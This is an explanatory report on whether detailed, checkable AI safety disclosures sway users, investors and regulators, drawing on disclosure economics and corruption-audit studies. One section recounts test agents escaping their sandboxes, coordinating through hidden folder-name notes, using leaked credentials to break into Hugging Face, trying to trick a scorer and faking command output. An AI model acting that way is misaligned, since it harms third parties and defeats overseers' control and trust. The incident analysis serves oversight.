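# Do specific, checkable AI safety disclosures change what users, investors and regulators do?

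## What makes a safety disclosure specific and checkable

An AI safety disclosure is a public statement in which a company that builds or uses artificial intelligence describes the harm its systems could do, or have done, and what it does about that harm. Some are a single sentence on a website about developing AI responsibly, while others are long technical documents full of test results. The disclosures that attract the most attention come from developers of general-purpose models, the large systems that one company trains and many others build on, such as those behind ChatGPT. These developers still largely decide for themselves what to publish. No broad rule in US law requires them to tell the public when a model behaves dangerously in testing, according to a CNA explainer from September 2026.

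Many AI safety statements are safety pledges, which are general statements of intent that name no test, threshold, date or result. Others name a model, a test and a score, or give a dated account of something that went wrong. The more concrete statements may not count for more with people deciding whether to trust the company. People may never see the details or may not understand them, and many will already have an opinion of the company that a test score does little to change.

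### Two properties that come apart

A claim is specific to the extent that it names the system, test, number, date or event it is about. It is verifiable if someone other than the claimant can find out whether it is true. Specific claims are often verifiable, but not always. For example, a company might write that its newest model refused 97% of 1,200 requests for help with a cyberattack. That claim is very specific, but if the company keeps the requests to itself, nobody else can find out whether the 97% is right.

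Verifiable also does not mean verified. Test code can sit on a public server for years without anybody running it.

Sixteen companies signed commitments to the Biden administration that included a promise to secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites other researchers' finding that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had made nothing public about how they kept that promise. Outsiders therefore had no disclosure from those 11 companies to check.

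OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave much more detail about risk. Both published risk test results when they released the models that Wan and colleagues scored, o3 and Claude 4, but neither published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Outsiders can run other tests on the public product, but it is not always the same as what the company tested. OpenAI, for example, measures hacking ability with its production safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers cannot switch them off.

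IBM published the code and prompts for the risk tests of its Granite 3.3 model. It also released the model's weights, so anyone with the hardware can rerun the tests and compare the results.

The remaining claims are vague but confirmed by an outsider. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's early explanation, as Fortune (2026) reported it, was that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent. The explanation included no count of agents and no record of what they did. Investigators from METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their findings broadly support OpenAI's explanation but are less flattering, because the most common aim in the agents' written reasoning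 was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

| | Outsiders cannot check it | Outsiders can check it, or have |
|---|---|---|
| **Names little** | The promise to secure model weights, where the company published nothing further | OpenAI's statement that its agents were only trying to solve a test |
| **Names the model, the test and the result** | OpenAI's risk test results for o3, without code or prompts | IBM's risk tests of Granite 3.3, with code and prompts |

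The top right cell is odd because a claim needs some content before anyone can confirm it, and no auditor could confirm "we take safety seriously." The cell usually holds claims that look vague to the public but that someone with private access has compared with the details. A third-party audit (a check by a body that does not belong to the claimant) often works this way. The public gets the auditor's word that the claim holds up, but perhaps not much that would help anyone choose between two products.

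The columns also don't have simple yes-or-no answers. Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account of the break-in with its own server records, but Hugging Face's users could not. So it helps to ask who can check a claim and what checking it would take.

### System cards, safety frameworks and incident reports

Most of the detailed material comes in one of three types of document. One is the system card, a developer's report on one AI model or product, usually with safety test results. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, sorts the usual contents into four groups: what the system is for, what model and data it uses, how the developer measured its performance, and its known limits and biases. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers safety tests from before and after release and evaluations by outside groups. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus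 4.1 has long sections on red-teaming, where testers try to make the model misbehave, and on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model will read.

Meta also publishes 22 system cards, most of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. The term "system card" therefore covers documents with very little in common. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that the lack of a standard format makes it hard for buyers to compare products.

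A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Its central part is the threshold, the point at which the company would add safeguards or decline to release a model. Seven of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored had published such thresholds. A framework is much more specific than a pledge because it promises that the company will take a certain step if a test comes out a certain way. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept that promise until a model reaches the threshold, and then only if the company publishes the test result.

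An incident report is a dated account of something that went wrong with an AI system, its cause and the response. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, is one of the fullest examples. It describes the test environment, the warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion, the intrusion itself, how staff discovered it, and what the company plans to change.

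### Who has a choice to make

Users decide whether to use a product and how much to rely on it. Business customers decide whether to buy it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that a good system card also helps these customers decide where a person needs to check the output. Investors decide whether to buy, hold or sell shares. Regulators decide whether to open an investigation, and legislators decide whether to write a new rule.

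Users, investors and regulators do not all see the same information. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but the agency's copies are not public, so customers and shareholders may be unable to check a claim that an official can. By contrast, US securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

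Specific claims also carry a legal risk that pledges mostly avoid. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a company whose claims about its safeguards prove inaccurate. The agency can check a statement that names a safeguard and what it blocks much more easily than a promise to act responsibly.

### How much checkable material there is

Wan and colleagues provide the best count of disclosures by AI developers. Their index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each recording whether the company has disclosed a particular piece of information. Seven of the 13 companies prepared their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the research team compiled the rest from public documents. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

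Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of the models' risks at release. The other nine may well have run such tests without publishing the results, which the indicator also requires. Two companies released enough to reproduce their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Three published evidence that their safeguards work, but none of that evidence is reproducible. Wan and colleagues suspect that capability scores help sell a product, while risk results invite lawsuits.

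"Reproducible" is a strict standard in these figures because it requires public code and prompts. Letting an outside laboratory test a model in private would not meet it, though five companies did name the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risk. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures may be out of date. The fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, overstates the decline because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made several of the others harder to satisfy.

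Disclosure is much sparser outside the well-known AI developers. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT FutureTech group, covers the 100 largest listed companies in the world and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. It uses 539 public documents to code whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A company only had to recognise that a risk exists, whether or not it described any response, so most pledges about a particular danger would count. Even so, 32% of the top 100 acknowledged none of the risks. For the top 1,000 the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

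The sample included 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100, such as Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of them (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination, and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of the people who design or use it. Across all 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe a panel of experts considered a risk and how many companies mentioned it.

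OpenAI and Anthropic are not in this study because neither had listed its shares. Both publish far more about misalignment than the average company in it, so the 15% describes big listed technology companies, not all frontier AI companies. The finding about safeguards seems to apply more widely. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risk, but they seldom said which risk a measure was meant to reduce, which readers need to know to judge whether it is adequate.

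Voluntary reporting schemes have not fixed this so far. In the first round of the international Hiroshima AI Process framework, 24 organisations submitted reports, and reviewers found the answers hard to compare or verify. A revised version with more structured questions came out in May 2026, but according to Saeri and colleagues, a company could still complete it without naming any risk it faces.

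### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software by itself) has to find and exploit flaws in programs. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that were supposed to have no route to the internet.

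On 8 July agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a server for software packages that OpenAI ran internally. They were already using the server to leave one another notes in folder names. Agents then used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online to search Hugging Face for material that would help with the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

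Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, was the first public account and reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and had reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day, promising a technical report (OpenAI, 2026). It published the 37-page report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

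Outsiders could check some parts of this story much better than others. The break-in itself is well supported, because two companies with different interests held separate records of it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its own records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, which agrees with OpenAI's account of the motive.

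Anyone can also look up one piece of the evidence online. Willison (2026) points to the public release notes for Artifactory, which list eight security flaws and credit OpenAI with reporting them. The notes establish that the software had serious flaws, but not which ones the agents used.

The public depends on METR and Redwood for information about the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's summary of their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, around 700 of them joined the attack, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command output. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. Three of them worked at its offices for six days in total, according to the opening of their report as reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning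 and collaboration* (2026). They also stated there that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they had marked.

People disagree about how independent that makes the investigation. OpenAI chose the period, 7 to 13 July, and the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and its plans for repair. The investigators could not run the main model involved. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* added that the team had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken a small part in the attack. One commenter refused to call the report independent because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another noted that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the first data proved inadequate. These comments are opinions, but the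 investigators themselves disclosed the main limits. These limits seem to narrow what the report covers more than they undermine its findings about that week. METR's report also gives readers more raw evidence than OpenAI's. It quotes a good deal of model reasoning, while OpenAI's has almost none verbatim, as the LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains.

OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack is harder to check, because only OpenAI holds those records. Its technical report describes a security alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI patched the server, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning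 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these admissions, which are detailed and embarrassing, but no outsider had a mandate to test them. The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) both credit CrowdStrike, a security company, with helping to validate the findings. A reader with only those two documents has to take that on trust as well.

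According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since urged AI companies to log incidents like this one systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### Compared with what?

US lawmakers have been debating stronger controls on AI since July, but the disclosures may not be the reason. An AI system had just broken into another company, which would have been news whatever OpenAI wrote about it. A two-sentence admission might have had the same effect as 37 pages. A specific, checkable disclosure makes a difference only if people behave differently than they would have after a pledge or silence. Nobody can observe what the Senate would have done in July 2026 if OpenAI had been vaguer, so a single case like this can't show whether such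 disclosures change behavior, however well documented it is.

Experiments avoid the problem by creating the comparison. Researchers give the information to randomly chosen people and give others a vaguer version or none. Apart from chance, any sizeable difference between the groups afterwards must come from the information. A field experiment does this in ordinary life and measures real behaviour, such as votes cast. In a survey experiment, people read a hypothetical case and say how they would react.

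The two can give quite different answers to what looks like the same question, and the plainest reason is attention. Someone who agrees to take a survey reads the paragraph about the safety test because it is on the screen. Someone who gets a leaflet through the door may throw it away. If the information does nothing to people who never take it in, then

average effect in the field = share of people who take it in × effect on those people.

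Suppose a message persuades 10 of every 100 people who read it, and one person in five reads it. A survey in which everyone reads the message would find an effect of 10 percentage points and a field experiment would find 2, and both would be correct. The field researcher might also report that 2 points is too small to distinguish from zero, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that the message doesn't persuade people.

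Attention is only one reason why surveys probably overstate what would happen in real life, and the size of the overstatement will vary from case to case. People can say they would drop an unsafe product without having to give up a tool that works and perhaps retrain a whole office. They can often guess which answer makes them look responsible. Surveys also tend to leave out whatever competes with the message in real life, such as price, habit, loyalty and the other side's reply.

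Surveys do have a large advantage for this subject because they let a researcher vary detail and auditing separately. The researcher can write four versions of the same announcement, one for each cell of the grid above, including one that adds detail without an auditor and one that adds an auditor but keeps the claim vague. Real disclosures rarely allow this comparison. OpenAI's long report, for example, presented the detail, the outside investigators' involvement and the bad news together.

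## Why a checkable claim should persuade more than a pledge

Customers usually know much less about an AI model than the company that built it. Economists studied the same problem in hiring and the used-car market, and around 1980 they built two kinds of model to work out when a listener should believe someone with something to sell. In the first, the speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener often learns nothing. In the second, the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, and the listener ends up learning everything. A pledge is close to the first model. A claim that outsiders can check moves a company towards the second, though AI companies rarely get all the way there.

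### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that honest and dishonest speakers can make equally easily and at no expense. It can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job that suits someone with high ability and an undemanding job that suits someone with low ability. It thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability, and Rayco can believe her even though it cannot check what she says.

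Suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin put Rayco's gain at 1 if a high-ability person gets the demanding job, 3 if a low-ability person gets the undemanding one, and 0 for a mismatch. If high and low ability are equally likely, Rayco gains 0.5 on average by giving her the demanding job and 1.5 by giving her the undemanding one, so she gets the undemanding job no matter what she says. If her ability is high, she misses the better-paid job because she cannot prove it.

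A careful AI developer that can only issue a pledge has the same problem, because nearly every developer wants customers to think its models are safe, whether or not they are.

In practice the interests of speaker and listener often overlap in part. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender reports. They showed that the sender will report only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that the receiver generally learns more when the two want similar things. (Their original proof contained mistakes, but the theorem is correct, according to Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, published in 2021.)

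An example with invented numbers shows why the report has to be coarse. Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and customers cannot see it. The developer wants customers to believe the score is 10 points higher than it is, but no higher, perhaps because customers who trusted the model far too much would have accidents and blame the developer. Customers then can't rely on an exact score. If they believed it, the developer would add 10 points, and if they learned to subtract 10, it would add 20.

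Customers can still learn something from the words "weak" and "strong", though. Suppose they take "weak" to mean a score below 30 out of 100 and "strong" to mean a score above it. They will guess the middle of each range, which is 15 for "weak" and 65 for "strong". Suppose also that the developer wants them to guess 10 points above its true score. If its score is 20, it wants a guess of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it admits to "weak". If its score is 40, it wants a guess of 50, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully chooses "strong". The cutoff has to be 30 because a developer with that score wants a guess of 40, halfway between 15 and 65. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no cutoff would keep it truthful and customers would learn nothing.

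So a statement can be vague without being evasive. When nobody can check a statement, a sensible listener may learn only a rough category from it, and writing "97%" instead of "strong" then adds no information.

Farrell and Rabin also doubt that people are as ruthless as they are in these models. Listeners usually start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. People also seem to lie less, and question one another less, than game theory predicts. A safety pledge may therefore persuade some readers even where a strict model implies that they should ignore it.

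### How far a claim should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. For a buyer who wonders if a developer is careful, it reads:

P(careful | claim) = P(careful) × P(claim | careful) ÷ [P(careful) × P(claim | careful) + P(careless) × P(claim | careless)].

P(careful) is how likely the buyer thought it was, before the disclosure, that the developer was careful. P(claim | careful) is the chance that a careful developer would make the claim, and P(claim | careless) is the chance that a careless one would.

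Suppose there are 200 developers, half of them careful, and a buyer cannot tell which are which. If all 200 publish a pledge, half of the developers with a pledge are careful, so the buyer still puts the chance that any one of them is careful at 50%.

Next, suppose 90 of 100 careful developers publish a passing safety test, and so do 30 of 100 careless ones, whether by luck, by choosing an easy test or by making the result up. The buyer should now be 75% confident that a publisher is careful, because 90 of the 120 publishers are. If auditing cuts the number of careless publishers to 5, that confidence should rise to about 95%.

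| What the company publishes | Careful developers that publish it | Careless developers that publish it | Belief that a publisher is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A passing test | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A passing test with an audit | 90% | 5% | about 95% |

These rates are made up, and the real ones for AI developers are unknown. Belief depends on the ratio between the two middle columns, which is 1 for the pledge, 3 for the test and 18 for the audited test. Detail raises the ratio when it gives an auditor something definite to check, because careless companies then find the claim harder to make. Detail alone doesn't change the ratio if a careless company can publish the same number.

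A buyer who requires 80% confidence would buy only after the audited test. The unaudited test raised that buyer's confidence by 25 percentage points but did not lead to a purchase. This is another reason a survey can find a large effect on trust even when sales do not change.

The same disclosure can change one buyer's decision but not another's, because buyers start with different beliefs. If buyers must be 80% confident before they buy, the unaudited test changes the decisions of those who started between about 57% and 80%. The audited test also changes the decisions of much more doubtful buyers, down to a starting confidence of about 18%. Buyers who started above 80% would have bought after reading the pledge, or after reading nothing.

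A disclosure can also be detailed, true and audited and still change nothing because people expected it. Suppose a customer thinks a model will comply with 30 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer publishes a measured figure. A simple version of Bayes' rule for quantities is

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (published figure − old estimate).

The weight runs from 0, if the customer ignores the figure, to 1, if the customer trusts it completely. (The formula is exact when the customer's uncertainty and the measurement error both follow bell curves.) If the published figure is 30, as the customer expected, the estimate stays at 30 whatever the weight. If the published figure is 70, an unaudited report with a weight of 0.2 moves the estimate to 38, and an audited one with a weight of 0.9 moves it to 66. Auditing raises the weight, so it changes the estimate little when the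 figure is close to what the customer expected. It may still make the customer more certain of the 30, which could matter to someone who dislikes risk.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth, and shows that neutral news leaves every prior belief unchanged. A pledge that all developers sign is neutral. An audited figure of 30 is informative even though it would not move a customer who expected 30, because it would alarm one who expected 2.

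The developer's choice of test matters too, because an auditor can confirm a score without confirming that the test was hard. Suppose every careful developer passes a test, a quarter of careless developers also pass, and an auditor confirms all the results. Among the 200 developers, 100 careful and 25 careless ones pass, so a buyer who reasons correctly is 80% confident that a company that passes is careful. The buyer accepts all 125, and one in five of them is careless even though every published result is true.

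### When a false claim does not pay

The figures above assume that auditing discourages careless companies from claiming a pass, and whether it does depends on what a false claim costs them. As Kartik observes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of direct communication assume either cheap talk or information that people can withhold but not falsify. AI companies fall in between, since they can lie and may pay for it. A company that cares only about money will avoid a false claim if

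probability of detection × (fine + lost reputation) > gain from the claim.

"Lost reputation" here means the dollar value of the business the company would lose after exposure. Suppose a false safety claim would bring in $50 million of extra contracts and the fine is $1 million. Even if detection were certain, the company would still be $49 million ahead after the fine, so exposure would also have to cost it more than $49 million in business for lying to be unprofitable. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine and the lost business together would have to exceed $500 million, so the lost business alone would have to exceed $499 million.

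Auditing helps by raising the probability of detection. If lying would earn the company $50 million and exposure would cost it a $1 million fine plus $99 million in lost business, the total penalty is $100 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $10 million and lying is profitable. If an audit raises the chance to 80%, the expected penalty is $80 million and lying loses money. The break-even point is a 50% chance of detection. A regulator could also raise the fine, but with a 10% chance of detection and no loss of business, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable.

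Reputational loss is the least certain part of this calculation because it depends on how the audience responds. If customers never hear that a company's test result was false, or hear and keep buying, the company loses only the fine. But a false claim also wins few contracts if nobody reads it. Deterrence is perhaps weakest when a claim attracts attention at a model's launch and the correction two years later does not.

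The condition also covers only deliberate lies, so it doesn't address a company that honestly misreads its own test, or one that publishes its three best results and leaves out the rest.

### Why silence should look bad

Even if penalties are high enough that no company lies, a developer with a bad result can still say nothing. In the example of the 200 developers without auditing, 80 publish no test and 70 of those are careless, so the chance that a silent company is careful is only 12.5%.

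Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied sellers whose statements anyone can check for free after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box. These sellers can stay silent or be vague, but they cannot make false statements. Grossman contrasts such statements with a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is hard to verify because it doesn't specify what "best" means. "We are committed to the highest standards of AI safety" is hard to verify for the same reason.

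Grossman describes a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should assume six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. Because the buyer always assumes the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

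Unravelling is the prediction that if sellers can prove their claims at no cost, all but the worst will disclose. Suppose customers would pay five AI developers $90, $70, $50, $30 and $10 for a licence if they knew each developer's test results. They know these five values but not which developer has which.

If all five developers stay silent, customers offer each of them the average, $50. The developers worth $90 and $70 can get more by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that a silent developer is worth $50, $30 or $10, and they offer $30, so the $50 developer publishes too. The offer to the last two falls to $20, so the $30 developer publishes, and customers know that the one still silent is worth $10.

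The argument holds even without competition among sellers. Grossman modelled a monopolist with no long-term relationship to its customers because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. The apple buyer only needs to ask what the seller could have written but didn't. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. At equilibrium the buyer is extremely sceptical, so the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

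Such a buyer would count a vague pledge against a company that could have offered proof. If a company could have published a test score but writes only that its model "meets or exceeds industry standards", the buyer concludes that the model meets them and no more. In the cheap-talk model, a pledge is merely uninformative because the company has no way to prove its claim.

Grossman also considers qualities that are too expensive to describe or verify, such as how well a car is built. Buyers can still see whether the car breaks down. In Grossman's model, sellers of good and bad cars alike end up offering a full warranty against breakdowns, because rational buyers take anything less as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. The warranty doesn't tell buyers how good the car is, but it protects them if it is bad. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers if its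 model leaks their data. Customers would not have to understand the safeguards, but they would need to be able to tell that the model had caused the leak.

### Why companies stay silent anyway

In the 2025 count by Wan and colleagues, only four of 13 leading developers had published tests of their models' risks at release. If unravelling worked fully, customers would have assumed the worst about the other nine, and most of those nine would have published their tests to avoid that assumption.

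One obstacle is that disclosure can be difficult or risky. Grossman assumed that sellers could communicate and prove their claims with almost no expense or effort, but he noted that this isn't always true, since explaining the details of ulcer research to a patient might take four years of medical training. AI developers face risks besides lawsuits. Publishing the prompts from a test of hacking ability, for example, could help hackers.

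Publication costs can stop the unravelling partway. If publishing costs each of the five developers $25 per licence, the $90 developer publishes and keeps $65, and the $70 developer publishes and keeps $45. The other three are worth $30 on average, so customers offer a silent developer $30. The $50 developer would keep only $25 by publishing, so it stays silent. The silent group now includes a decent developer as well as the worst one, and a customer would be wrong to assume that a silent developer is worth only $10.

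Customers may also not know what information the company has. The apple buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his main result in effect assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," and he left the more realistic case for later work. With AI, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company ran a test and hid the result or never ran it. Not testing for a serious danger is hardly reassuring, but it is different from finding the danger and concealing it.

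Complexity makes it easier to publish favourable results and leave out unfavourable ones, a practice called selective disclosure. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A rational buyer assumes the missing facts are no better than the worst one reported, but nobody can force the salesman to show the rest.

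Selective publication can make a specific, true claim almost uninformative. Suppose a careless model has a 50% chance of passing any given safety test, and its developer runs 20 tests and publishes three passes. The chance of getting at least three passes is over 99.9%, so customers learn almost nothing from them, even if an auditor confirms each one. If an outsider had picked the three tests in advance, the careless model would have passed them all only 12.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for a careful model that passes each test 95% of the time. A buyer who starts at even odds that the model is careful should move to about 87% confidence after three passes that the outsider chose, but stay at about 50% after three that the company chose.

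Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) think these problems are central to AI markets. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, they report an experiment on how people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. Suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks and say less about safety risks, limitations and performance in unfamiliar conditions. They can also delay or bury bad results, or make the product harder to understand. Erlei and colleagues base this on earlier disclosure research and did not measure how often AI companies do it.

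Even if disclosure is cheap and simple, unravelling depends on the audience reading silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, which let them separate senders who misjudged the receivers from senders who understood them.

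Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Receivers also acted on their own beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about senders who disclosed nothing.

Senders can benefit from silence even if receivers are only modestly overconfident about them. If the hidden information were a score from 1 to 5 and receivers treated silence as a 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 would gain by hiding their scores. These silent senders would average 1.5, so receivers would overrate them by an average of 1.5 points.

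Jin and colleagues found this weak scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, which AI customers often don't get either. If a company publishes no risk tests and goes years without a visible accident, its customers never find out what the tests would have shown. Receivers in the laboratory could also see that the sender had stayed silent, whereas someone choosing a chatbot may not know that other companies publish a document this one lacks. Ordinary users may therefore be even less sceptical than the people in the experiment. The experiment is probably a poorer guide to large investors and regulators, who compare many companies over many years and can ask what is missing.

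## What voters do when corruption audits are published

Elections show how people respond to checkable claims when nobody has asked them to pay attention. A corruption audit can specify a town, a contract and a sum of money. An outside body conducts the audit, and official vote counts show how people voted afterward. Mayors want to seem honest, just as AI developers want their models to seem safe, so a mayor's promise of clean government is probably about as informative as a safety pledge.

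The evidence conflicts. When Brazil's government published audits, voters seem to have voted out many corrupt mayors and rewarded clean ones. When researchers put similar findings on leaflets, this mostly had little effect on voters, and in one trial the parties of mayors who had misspent money gained votes.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen towns used federal money. The audit agency, the Controladoria Geral da União, drew the towns alongside the national lottery and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. The first draw picked 26 towns, and later draws picked 50 or 60 at a time. Municipalities with fewer than 450,000 people were eligible, about 92% of the total.

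Ten to fifteen auditors then spent about ten days in each town. They went through the accounts, checked that roads and schools existed, and asked residents for complaints. The agency sent each report to prosecutors and to the town's legislature, posted a summary online and gave it to the main media outlets.

The audit findings were specific. The town of São Francisco do Conde, for example, paid R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost around R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and had hired another firm to do the work for R$1.8 million. It had also given the mayor's family an apartment worth R$600,000.

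Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery as an experiment. They read the reports and counted how often auditors had found fraud in awarding contracts, diversion of public money, or overpayment for goods and services. They looked at the 373 towns whose mayors were in their first term and could stand again in October 2004. The audit came out before the election in 205 of these towns and after it in the other 168.

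The order of the audits was random, so the two groups of towns should differ only in what voters could have known on election day. Because auditors eventually visited both groups, Ferraz and Finan could also compare mayors who had the same number of violations but differed in whether they had faced informed voters.

On average, mayors with early audits were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election, but the standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. That average combines gains for mayors with no violations and losses for those with several. In towns with an early audit, about 53% of mayors with no violations won re-election, compared with about 20% of those with three. In towns with a late audit, about 40% won, however many violations the auditors later found.

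Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters had expected roughly one violation. Mayors who turned out to be cleaner than that gained, and mayors who turned out to be worse lost, as Bayes' rule predicts. Their preferred estimate can be written as

change in chance of re-election ≈ 7 points − 7 points × number of violations.

So an early audit that showed two violations cost a mayor about 7 points, and one that showed three cost about 14.

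These figures are less certain than they look. The formula leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations. With all 373 towns included, the estimated drop per violation shrinks from 7.0 points to 3.8 and is not statistically significant. Even without the 11 towns, the 7-point slope is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Ferraz and Finan also fitted a curve to all 373 towns and found a drop of 17.7 points at three violations, which is significant at the 5% level. So the result doesn't depend entirely on removing the outliers, but trying several shapes of curve gives more chances to find one that fits.

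### What local radio added

An audit summary on a government website will not reach many voters by itself. Brazilians bought few newspapers (about 42 copies per 1,000 people), and in small towns most local political news came from AM radio. About 27% of the towns in the study had their own station, where listeners could already complain about bad services and corruption on call-in shows.

The table gives the estimated change in a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points, when the audit came out before the vote. These estimates are calculated from the coefficients that Ferraz and Finan published for towns with five violations or fewer.

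| Violations found | All towns | No local station | One local station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7 | −3 | +24 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | +6 |
| 2 | −7 | −7 | −11 |
| 3 | −14 | −9 | −29 |

In towns without a local radio station, reelection rates after the audits differed little between clean and corrupt mayors. In towns with one, the gap between mayors with no violations and mayors with three was more than 50 percentage points. The estimates from all 373 towns are smaller. In a town with one station, the audit raised a clean mayor's chance of reelection by 17 points and lowered that of a mayor with three violations by 16.

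Nobody assigned radio stations at random, so the towns that had one may have differed in some other way that made voters more responsive. Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, income, inequality, population density and political competition, and the radio effect remained. They also measured the share of households that own a radio. A mayor with three violations lost 22 points where 90% of households had a radio and 8 points where 75% did. Local newspapers and television ownership made no difference.

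The study had no direct evidence that voters heard about the audits, only news stories. According to one, the challenger in the small city of Viçosa publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. Some voters may therefore have been responding to a rival's attack or a broadcaster's summary, and probably few read the report itself. It seems most people would learn what is in a system card in a similar way, because few customers will open one but journalists and competitors do.

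### Audit results on a leaflet

To test whether corruption information itself changes votes, Chong, De La O and colleagues delivered it to people's homes in Mexico about a week before the 2009 municipal elections (*Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, 2015). Mexican mayors could not serve a second term, so voters could punish a mayor only by voting against the mayor's party.

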